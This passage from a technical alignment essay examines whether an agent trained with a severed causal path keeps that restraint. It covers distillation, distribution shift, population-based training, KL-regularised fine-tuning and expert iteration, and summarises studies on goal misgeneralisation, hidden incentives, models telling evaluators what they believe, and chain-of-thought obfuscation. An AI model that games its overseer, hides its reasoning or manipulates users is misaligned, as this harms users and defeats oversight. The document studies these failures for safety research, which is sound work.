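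The researchers then trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once been bilingual quickly recovered its Korean, while the fresh student learned about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened in arithmetic, where the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

Developers don't usually have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues also tried imperfect teachers. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model by three standard methods and distilled each result into a fresh student. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on it. Distillation helped less when the teacher was worse. In arithmetic, one such teacher had 62% accuracy on the permitted operations and 6.8% on the forbidden ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the teacher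 produced by the best method.

The same process could help a cut survive. A teacher network might learn to push people and then be trained under a cut reward until it stops. It may still calculate internally that a push is worth 10. If that calculation no longer affects its outputs, distillation does not train a fresh student to develop it. Retraining on the uncut return would then have to build the calculation in the student, but only reconnect it in the teacher.

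The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a cut is a pattern of choice and Korean is an ability. At best, Lee and colleagues' fresh students resisted relearning about as well as a model that had never learned the ability. That is a lot of resistance for Korean, because learning a language takes many examples. Learning to push takes very few, since ordinary reinforcement learning can start strengthening the habit after one successful try.

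The fresh student also already has most of what it needs, because it learns from the cut planner's records how to find its way around and to take the short way whenever it is clear. It lacks only the knowledge that pushing clears the path and a reason to act on it. It may even need that knowledge for legitimate purposes, such as avoiding accidents. Distillation into a fresh student therefore probably protects a cut somewhat, but much less than it protects against relearning Korean.

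### Starting from a model that knows the uncut path

A pretrained language model was trained on text about people shoving, bribing and flattering one another, so it has learned many uncut causal paths before it trains on the planner's records. Distillation only has to change its choices in the situations the records cover. Lee and colleagues' bilingual student shows how much old knowledge can remain after such training. A pretrained student could agree with the cut planner on every record and still be able to compute that a push is worth 10.

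Still, a pretrained student may be more likely to learn the cut in the first place. It has a concept of a person and can reason about counterfactuals, so "plan as if you couldn't move people" might be simpler for it than a long list of forbidden devices. To a fresh network trained only on the barging task, a person may be just a shape that blocks the path. If so, the pretrained student would apply the cut more widely but lose it more easily under further training. The evidence that it would lose the cut more easily is better, because Lee and colleagues measured relearning directly.

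A pretrained student from a different model family than its teacher avoids some of the hidden transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a Nemotron model, from another developer, on its answers to unrelated questions. Nemotron's accuracy at counting letters was 9.8% before this training and 9.5% after. But a student from a different family still keeps what it learned in pretraining, and it can still learn from the meaning of the teacher's reasoning, as GPT-4o did from GPT-4o-mini's.

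Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise between fresh and pretrained students, which partly erases the old weights before distillation:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the model's weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to erase. The damaged network then learns to reproduce the outputs it gave before the damage. More erasure made the suppressed ability harder to relearn but required more training to repair the rest. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. When the researchers used the method on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained Google model, relearning slowed, but the score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%. They attribute the loss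 to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. Erasing part of a pretrained student in this way might also erase the concepts that made the cut easy to learn.

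## What happens to the cut when situations change

After deployment, a student encounters situations its training did not cover. Whether it still behaves as if the path were cut depends on what has changed, because a rule that works under one kind of change can fail under another.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose engineers take a planner with a severed causal path and keep its model of the barging task up to date. They compare the planner with students that matched its choices in training by learning simpler rules.

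Sometimes the state is new but causes work as before. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the long path and a person stands on the short one. In the planner's model, pushing the person doesn't open the short path, so neither pushing nor waiting brings any reward. The planner waits, provided its programmers made it break ties in favour of doing nothing. The student may have learned to take the long path whenever it is open, a rule that fitted every training episode. That rule doesn't cover a blocked long path, so the student falls back on its other tendencies, which may include pushing.

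A new situation may also add a route to the protected variable, such as the bell that startles people into the river. A student whose only restraint is "never push" will ring it. Whether the planner does too depends on how its programmers made the cut. If they deleted only the arrow from the push to the person's position, the planner will ring the bell. If they used the method of Farquhar and colleagues, which overwrites the person's position at every step, ringing the bell achieves nothing in the model, and the programmers don't have to delete another arrow.

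A mechanism can also change so that a harmless action starts to change the protected variable. In training, trying the short way while a person stood on it did nothing. After heavy rain the bank is slippery, and a person who sees the agent coming steps back and falls in. A student that has learned this, and whose only restraint is "never push", can take the short way twice and collect 10. A planner that overwrites the person's position predicts that the path will stay blocked and goes the long way. But if the rain has also loosened the slope above the person, taking the long way sends rocks down on them. The planner and a perfect copy of it still go that way, because the cut doesn't prevent accidental harm.

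Finally, the protected variable may look different. If a person is huddled under a large umbrella, the planner's perception software may label them an obstacle, and the planner will shove them aside because the cut covers only what is labeled a person. Once engineers correct the label, the cut will apply in the planner's next search. A student that learned not to push upright figures makes the same mistake but has no label to correct, so engineers have to retrain it. Overseers can change too. A student trained under a supervisor in a yellow jacket may have learned to leave people alone only when a yellow jacket is in view, whereas the planner's cut doesn't depend on who is watching.

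### Competent networks with the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, a network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a platform game where an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar agent that got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline of 55.50%, and even that difference may be because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

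The reward was correct throughout, and the agent's training score didn't reveal the problem. The same could happen with a student of a cut planner. But the coin agent learned the wrong goal, whereas a student that has lost the cut counts a means of reaching the goal that the planner was built to ignore. CoinRun had no severed path, so its results don't show how readily networks make that second mistake.

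Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is closer to the barging task. The agent collects keys and spends them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake. In the barging task, a clear path could play the same role as the keys. An agent trained under the cut earns 10 when the path is clear and 1 when it isn't, so it may learn to prefer clear paths for their own sake. The cut reward gives it no credit for clearing a path, but that preference could still lead it to try the bell.

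In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert robot. When they replaced the expert with a robot that always went in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could see its own reward. Acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. A student that has lost the cut would likewise be safer if a new situation made it incompetent than if it stayed skilled. The experiment also bears on changes of overseer, since a network that learned to follow whoever was guiding it would follow a successor who approved of pushing.

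In another of their experiments, the agent's own skill created the new situation. It earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better, so its experience didn't distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. A recommender could go wrong in the same way if it is too weak to change anyone's tastes during training, because its training then contains no evidence about leaving tastes alone.

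Shah and colleagues also found a small example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten dialogues in which the model asked for two unknown values and then worked out a sum. The prompt also told it to answer once it knew all the values, but when given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" So stating a rule in words may not be enough if every example also fits a different rule. This is a reason to be cautious about writing a cut into a prompt, though the example comes from one model and a very artificial task.

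More recent evidence on language models is harder to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin agent to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. It also describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at giving correct answers. The report classes this as a badly specified goal, because the feedback itself rewarded being convincing. The equivalent for a cut would be an overseer who approves actions that only appear to leave people alone.

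In the largest recent study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents, all small networks, to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. They then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 different pairings. Training had not specified how to choose, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairings predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the others. The agents mostly chose objects that shared features with their training goals, and shape usually mattered more than colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, by contrast, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

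A student that meets an unfamiliar device will probably treat it consistently, but it may judge similarity by how the device looks rather than by what it does to people. For example, it might avoid a long pole because the pole looks like something to push with, but still ring the bell.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

A planner with a severed causal path copes with new mechanisms because engineers can update its causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well enough to new situations must have learned its own causal model, whatever its architecture.

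In this setting, an agent makes one decision to maximise a known utility. Its regret, δ, is the gap between the best possible expected utility and what it gets. The environment shifts when someone fixes a variable at some value, changes its value by a rule that ignores all the other variables, or chooses among such changes at random. The agent is told which shift has occurred. If its regret is zero under every such shift, then for almost all environments the causal graph and probabilities of everything upstream of the utility can be recovered from its choices alone. If δ is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph.

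The proof uses the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a path is clear, and that on dry days the path is clear 70% of the time. An experimenter arranges a dry day with probability *q* and otherwise blocks the path. Guessing "clear" then earns $0.7q$ on average, and guessing "blocked" earns $0.3q + (1-q)$. The two are equal at $q = 5/7$. An experimenter who sees the agent switch at that point can calculate the 70% from it, and can recover other probabilities by varying other things.

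This theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility through the environment, so it covers guessing about a path but not the barging task, where the agent can push a person off the path. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. But in a related workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, they assume that the experimenter already knows how the decision affects the variables it acts on directly, and their method recovers the rest of the model. In the barging task, what the experimenter must already know includes the effect of a push on the person's position, which is the link the designer wants to cut.

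Another difficulty is that a deployed student might not be told that bells have started to startle people. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that have to use their own experience to work out what has changed, and must therefore keep information about the world in memory.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goal and keep the environment fixed. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as *n* steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. From its choices, one can estimate the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

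$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent does as well as possible on 51-step goals, the error is at most 0.1. If it succeeds only half as often as the best agent, the bound rises to about 0.14. So even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have learned a lot about how the world works.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the laws of the environment stay the same, and that every state can be reached from every other. The barging task breaks the last condition because anyone who ends up in the river stays there. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random.

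Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is good only at goals it must reach in the next step does not need a world model. Myopic training may therefore put less pressure on a network to learn what pushing leads to, except where predicting the overseer's approval requires it.

They also show that adapting to a new environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. Suppose a gate by the river always opens just when a person steps aside. An agent can predict both events without knowing whether the gate moves the person or the person opens the gate. Once the agent controls the gate, a cut on the person's position applies only if the gate moves the person. An agent that is good at many goals might still not know whether it does.

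### Why the theorems don't require the severed link

We can apply these results to a cut by treating the planner's altered diagram as the task. A student that does nearly as well as possible on the cut objective, over a wide enough range of shifts, must have learned the causal structure upstream of the reward in that diagram. This would include how people move on their own, how quickly the ice-cream melts, and whether a person on the path blocks it. A student that does well only in the original episode needs none of this, because "always take the long way" gets a perfect score there.

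But the altered diagram leaves out the effect of a push on the person's position, so even a wide range of shifts doesn't require the student to learn it. Suppose a push clears the path with probability *p*, and the extra step costs a small amount *c*. An agent that counts the effect, and falls back on the long way if the push fails, expects

$$10p + 1(1-p) - c = 1 + 9p - c.$$

The long way earns 1, so this agent pushes whenever $p > c/9$. With $c = 0.9$, it pushes once a push works more than 10% of the time. The cut planner goes the long way whatever $p$ is, so a student can't learn $p$ from its choices and can match them without knowing that people fall over.

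A student that has never learned that bells startle people would therefore behave like one that knows this but gives it no weight in choosing what to do. Their behavior would differ only once the first student found out, when it might start ringing bells. Testing across a wide range of shifts can show that a student ignores a device, but not whether it will keep doing so after learning what the device does.

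Knowledge of the causal structure also does not determine which objective the student pursues. Richens and Everitt prove, as a converse to their main result, that a causal model of the environment is enough to find the best policy for any utility defined on its variables. A student that knows what every device does could therefore pursue the uncut return just as well as the cut objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the related point that if an agent plans with a learned model and the wrong reward, a better model can make matters worse because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

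*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) states the problem formally. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every situation available for training. In such an environment, a training method that may return any sufficiently capable agent may return one that pursues the wrong objective in new situations. For example, if pushing is the only way to move people during training, the environment is ambiguous between the cut objective and the uncut return minus a large fine for pushing. Once there is a bell, the two objectives have different optimal policies, and an agent with the second objective rings the bell and loses 1 point on the cut objective.

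Changing the overseer raises a similar problem. Friedl and colleagues consider AI systems that answer questions and learn from an evaluator's marks. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will learn to say what the evaluator believes, even when the agent knows the evaluator is wrong. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent. The same probably applies to an overseer who marks a student down for using people as tools. The student may learn to predict the marks, and then ring the bell under an overseer who can't hear it.

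*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives bounds on how an agent will act in a new environment, assuming a world model guides its choices. But Friedl and colleagues note these bounds cover only proxy goals that remain statistically related to the true goal when the environment changes. A fine for pushing may be only weakly related to the cut objective once there are better ways to move people.

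### Whether the cut could be the simplest rule

The impossibility results apply to training that doesn't favour one capable agent over another. Real training favours some capable agents over others, and the best argument for optimism is that it may favour agents that preserve the cut.

Neural networks tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conjectures that this helps pretrained language models correct mistakes in their feedback, because what people meant may be simpler to represent than what they meant plus their errors. It cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels became more accurate than the weaker model. Similarly, broad training might make the cut simpler to represent than any list of forbidden devices.

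*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers a way to make this precise. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, which has two parts:

$$\text{total length} = L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{rule}).$$

The first part is the length of the rule, and the second is the length of the exceptions, which the rule doesn't predict. With more data, a longer rule can reduce the total length by leaving fewer exceptions, so the features a network tends to learn depend on how much data it has.

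Suppose, for example, that "never push" takes 20 bits, each extra device on the list takes 10, and the cut takes 100. A student that has seen only bells needs 30 bits for "never push and never ring". That rule would also fit a million more episodes with bells, so they wouldn't change it. With nine extra kinds of device, the list takes 110 bits and the cut is shorter. On this argument, a designer needs many different devices, not just many episodes.

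We don't know how much complexity a cut adds to the student, but there is reason to think it adds a lot. A student that predicts what happens when one person shoves another has learned a general law about shoving. To leave out its own shoves, it needs either an exception to that law or an extra step that ignores the predicted result when it scores its plans. A "never push" rule is also an addition, but a smaller one. The difference may be small for a pretrained student that already has the concept of acting as if it couldn't affect people.

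Simplicity doesn't guarantee good generalisation either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that identifying a bias towards simple models doesn't explain why that bias is good. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds tasks where the usual preference for simple functions isn't the best one. In CoinRun, "go right" was probably simpler for the network than "find the coin", so simplicity may have caused the failure.

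Experiments support the claim that variety in training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues' agent kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, because its short training episodes nearly always contained monsters. Training with longer episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed this.

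To measure how much variety is enough, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three small grid games and changed the share of levels in which the true goal and a proxy called for different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until these levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the games and 1% in the third. They also proved that when such levels are rare enough, an agent can follow the proxy everywhere and still be nearly optimal in training. In the barging task, if one episode in a thousand contains a bell, a student that always rings it loses only 0.001 points per episode on the cut objective, so training could easily stop before correcting this behaviour.

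The proposed remedy is to train against an adversary that seeks levels where the agent has high regret. If the agent's worst-case regret is within a small ε of the lowest possible, its regret is at most ε under any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. The method worked better than ordinary training in most cases, but it depended on good estimates of the best achievable score. In the game with keys and chests, poor estimates made one version worse than ordinary training. When the best score was known exactly and the adversary could edit levels, agents generalised well even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goal from the proxy.

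This method suits a designer who has a cut planner, because running the planner on any level gives the best possible score on the cut objective for that level. Generating the right levels is the difficult part. When no training level separated the goal from the proxy, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could create such a level. For example, an adversary that can move walls and people but can't add a bell will never find the episode in which "never push" fails.

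## What further optimisation does to the cut

Further optimisation can undo the cut in a network even if its environment stays the same. Developers train many copies and keep the best, fine-tune on new rewards, or put the network back inside a planner and retrain it. Each step has its own measure of success, and a designer who cut the path in one measure may have left it open in another.

### A game against one's past self

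*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a very small game in which this happens. In each round, an agent cooperates or defects against its own choice from the previous round.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last round, defecting earns half a point more now, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round and one that always defects gets −1/2, so cooperating earns more in the long run.

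Krueger and colleagues nevertheless want the agent to defect. Cooperation here stands for changing the world now to profit later, as a recommender does when it makes its users' tastes easier to predict. To prevent this, they set the discount factor to 0, the strictest form of myopic training, so that each action gets credit only for the reward in the same round. This cuts the path from an action through the next round to later reward. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the agent's only parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. Agents trained this way almost always learn to defect.

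The researchers then added an outer loop, a second optimisation process that selects or adjusts learners by results their own training ignores. They used population-based training, which runs many agents, each in its own copy of the game. At fixed intervals it ranks the agents by their latest reward, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The payoffs stayed the same, and each agent's own training still had a discount of 0. But with large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate. A large population is more likely to contain an exceptional cooperator, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

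The same thing happened in a prediction task. A program had to guess two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess for both was 0. But guessing above 0.5 for one stopped the other from varying at the next step, which made it easy to predict. Ordinary training produced programs that guessed close to 0, while population-based training often produced ones that guessed high.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when it is present in the environment but the learner behaves as if it were not. Myopic training hides the extra reward for cooperating, and adding an outer loop can reveal it again without any change to the reward.

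### How the outer loop finds the path

One cause is that an outer loop can work on a longer time scale than the training inside it. An agent that has cooperated for several rounds has earned more reward by the end of an interval than one that has defected, so the outer loop copies it. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last *T* rounds. Cooperation returned only when *T* was greater than 1.

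Population-based training brought it back even when it ranked the agents after every round. In that case the cause is probably a correlation between an agent's actions in successive rounds. Agents mostly repeat what they did before, so an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round and is now receiving the benefit.

The payoff table tells us how strong the correlation has to be. The reward is 1 if the agent cooperated last round, minus 1/2 if it cooperates now, minus a constant 1/2. Write $p_C$ for the probability that it cooperated last round given that it cooperates now, and $p_D$ for the same probability given that it defects now. The average rewards are then

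$$\text{cooperate: } p_C - 1, \qquad \text{defect: } p_D - \tfrac12,$$

and cooperation looks better whenever

$$p_C - p_D > \tfrac12 .$$

The present choice has no effect on the previous one. But any process that only compares average rewards will credit the present choice with a difference in reward that comes from the correlation between the two.

Krueger and colleagues describe a case in which five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 in that round, and the outer loop copies it over a second agent. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2 while the original drops to −1/2. One round later, both defectors have also defected in the previous round, so both earn −1/2 and the outer loop starts to overwrite them with cooperators.

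The correlation can mislead a learner without any outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. Krueger and colleagues set its discount to 0 and had it act at random a tenth of the time. In three of the five runs they show in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In a larger set, 10 of 30 runs ended up mostly cooperating. These failures occurred only when the agent was given one invented memory of defecting twice in a row and began as if it had just cooperated; otherwise, it always learned to defect. Once cooperation had set in, it persisted for 50,000 rounds.

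In the cooperating runs, the averages for the two actions both stayed around −0.07. By the formulas above, $p_C$ was then about 0.93 and $p_D$ about 0.43, which puts them exactly at the threshold. An agent with those probabilities cooperates 86% of the time, consistent with the observed behaviour. The balance is stable because an agent that switches to defecting gains for one round and then receives −1/2 until the average for defecting falls back.

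Something similar could happen to a recommender that learns from its own logs. If it has shown a user sensational news for months, the user may have come to like such news and click on it more than they would have at the start. Crediting each recommendation only with its immediate click doesn't remove the advantage this gives sensational news.

### Context swapping and the recommender simulation

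Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, in which *N* agents play *N* copies of the game and each agent moves to the next copy after every round, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever agent arrives next. Because population-based training ranks agents against one another, helping a rival doesn't improve an agent's own rank. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, and it stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. But with only ten agents and a selection step after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each agent eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

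It worked less well in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts what each user will click on and uses this to choose the top article. Users who like the top article visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever topic the network shows them. The network can become more accurate by learning users' tastes, or by ending up with users whose tastes are easy to predict.

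Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommender networks at a time, and every ten steps population-based training replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy rose faster than it did without this selection, but the mix of users and their tastes also changed faster, and tastes changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the service usually had only one type of user left. At the same accuracy, selection caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it, so a trial with weak recommenders would have made selection look harmless.

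Context swapping had little effect on the drift here. The copies of the service had come to have different users, so a network that moved to a new copy often had to make different predictions.

Farquhar and colleagues reused the simulation and put the cut in the outer loop. The networks still learned by ordinary gradient descent, but population-based training ranked them with a path-specific score that excluded clicks gained by changing users' tastes. Over 100 random seeds, tastes drifted less than under the ordinary score, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed as much as before, as the researchers intended, because they had not protected it. Context swapping at first reduced drift by slowing the networks' learning, but it later made them more accurate and ended with more drift. No score could have eliminated drift, because even random recommendations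 cause some in this simulation.

The outer loop exploited the path more when its score included the changed tastes than when it left them out. Many companies run outer loops without calling them that. For example, engineers who train several recommenders with a cut reward and release the one that keeps users longest are selecting on the uncut return.

### Fine-tuning on the uncut return

Fine-tuning can reward the severed path directly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting network, so that it keeps what it has already learned. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, π the new one and *R* the return, training looks for the π that maximises

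$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

Here *y* runs over complete plans, the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives $\log\pi(y) = \log\pi_0(y) + R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and therefore

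$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta} .$$

When we compare two plans, the constant cancels:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(\text{reward gap})/\beta} .$$

Suppose a distilled student in the barging task takes the long way 99.9% of the time, and in the remaining 0.1% pushes the person and then takes the short way. The uncut return is 1 for the long way and 10 for pushing, a gap of 9. With β = 1, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of pushing by $e^9$, or about 8,100, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 89%. With β = 3, it multiplies the odds by about 20, which raises the probability to 2%.

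| Chance of the push plan before fine-tuning | After, β = 3 | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Exactly 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the starting model if β is small enough. For the student that pushes once in a thousand episodes, pushing becomes more likely than not when β drops below 1.3.

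If the developers instead fine-tune on the path-specific objective, pushing first and going the long way immediately earn the same reward, so fine-tuning doesn't change the relative odds of the two plans. It therefore neither strengthens nor weakens the student's restraint.

The penalty also protects less than its size suggests if developers periodically replace the reference network with the latest version, as they do in some long training runs. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL models, whose training recipe includes this step. Three full rounds at β = 3, each measured from the end of the last, multiply the odds by $e^3$ three times, for a total of $e^9$, the same as a single round at β = 1.

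A cruder rule can resist further optimisation better than the cut does. A student that generalises the cut correctly takes the short way whenever it is clear, so a single accidental push is enough to earn 10 and give training something to reinforce. Suppose another student has learned "always take the long way" and departs from it once in a thousand decisions. It has to push by mistake and then take the short way by mistake, which happens about once in a million episodes, and fine-tuning at β = 1 raises that only to 0.8%.

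The effect of light fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict the effect of heavier fine-tuning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that fine-tuning makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with $e^{R/\beta}$ in the starting model. When β is large, this depends on whether the behaviour earns more on average. When β is small, a few very high rewards can make the behaviour more common even if its average reward is low. Suppose a student occasionally interferes by moving people, and does so in one of twenty equally likely ways, of which nineteen earn 0 and one earns 10. The average is 0.5, less than the long way earns. At β = 10, fine-tuning makes interference slightly rarer. At β = 3 it multiplies the odds of interference by about 1.7, and at β = 1 by about 400.

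### A probability of exactly zero

In the formula, a plan that the starting policy never chooses keeps zero probability however high its reward, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. The KL penalty also excludes such a plan, because the penalty becomes infinite if the new policy gives the plan any probability.

A deterministic cut planner pushes with probability zero, but distillation doesn't carry that zero over to its student. As Wu and colleagues note, the function that language models use to turn their internal scores into probabilities gives every permitted option a positive probability. The same function is standard in networks that choose among a fixed set of actions. Programmers can get a true zero by having separate software block the action, but that software blocks only the actions on its list, so the student can still take others, such as ringing the bell.

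Testers also cannot easily distinguish a zero probability of pushing from a small one. Wu and colleagues calculate that if something does not happen in 8,192 independent tries, its probability could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. A student that never pushed in that many episodes might therefore still push once in 2,700, and fine-tuning at β = 1 would raise that rate to 75%. To be equally confident that the rate after fine-tuning will be below 1%, testers would need about 2.4 million episodes without a push.

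The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real training learns only from the episodes it samples. If a student pushes once in a million episodes on average, a run of 100,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no push, and so no rewarded push to reinforce. A very small probability can therefore have the same effect as zero for a while.

Penalties that tie a new policy to one cloned from an expert, which *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies, can also make training unstable. Far from the expert's demonstrations, the cloned policy can become almost certain of a single action, and the penalty for any other action then becomes very large. Softening the cloned policy to deal with this also makes a push more likely at the start of further training.

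### When the planner retrains the network

Expert iteration alternates planning with distillation. A neural network outputs promising actions and an estimate of the reward that will follow from each state. A planner uses both to guide its search, and usually finds better actions than the network would pick alone. Engineers then train the network to imitate the planner's choices, and the improved network guides the next search. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, was trained this way.

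If the planner's model lacks the arrow in every round, the loop can renew the cut. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the student's chance of pushing to 2%. The planner evaluates the push using a model in which pushing doesn't open the path, so it records the long way as the right choice. Training the student to imitate that choice lowers the 2% again. The planner can also supply choices for states the student reaches in its own play, which the original recordings may not have covered.

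But the network's estimates can carry the path back into the search. Suppose the planner looks only one step ahead and then asks the network how much reward to expect. If engineers trained those estimates on what actually happened, and the student pushed in a fraction *q* of past episodes, then the estimate for "person on the path" is

$$V = (1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot 10 = 1 + 9q .$$

With *q* = 2%, the estimate is 1.18. In the planner's model a push leaves the person on the path, so the planner scores the push at 1.18. Going the long way ends the episode with 1. Unless a cost for delay exceeds the 0.18 difference, the planner now prefers pushing or waiting, which it scores equally, to going the long way. If it pushes, the next episodes return 10, the estimate rises, and the network learns to push more often. Throughout, the planner's model has no arrow from the push to the person's position.

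Engineers can avoid this by training the estimates on returns computed inside the same cut model that the search uses, where the value of "person on the path" stays at 1.

If a planner learns its model from experience, each round adds new records of what pushing does, and retraining the model on them will restore the deleted arrow unless the software removes it every time. Because the two plans tie, the network's own suggestion may also determine which one the planner records. Training on that record would then reinforce the student's existing habit.

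### Rewarding one output changes another

The odds formula treats every situation separately, so if no fine-tuning episode has a person on the path, the ideal solution leaves the student's behaviour towards people unchanged. A real network, however, uses the same weights in every situation, so fine-tuning on those episodes may still change how it behaves towards people.

Suppose a training step of size η reinforces action *a* in situation *s*, where the action did better than usual by an amount *A*. To a first approximation, the log probability of pushing in some other situation $s'$ changes by

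$$\eta A\; \nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(\text{push}\mid s') .$$

If fine-tuning rewards the student for shoving fallen branches off the short route, it moves the weights in a direction that makes shoving branches more likely. This also changes the probability of shoving people, unless the direction is perpendicular to the one that makes shoving people more likely. The two directions probably point partly the same way, so the student becomes more likely to shove people even though no episode contained a person.

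The clearest recent evidence of such spillover comes from language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) reports that training models with a penalty that depended only on the final answer still made their written reasoning less informative about bad behaviour. The paper describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may do the same with its reasoning, since the same network writes both. And because the answer depends on the reasoning before it, training also reinforces whatever reasoning tends to lead to a safe-looking answer.

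Using separate networks for the two outputs would block the first route, which runs through shared weights. In the second route, credit passes back from a later output to an earlier one. MONA stops such credit from passing between steps, but it does not address shared weights.

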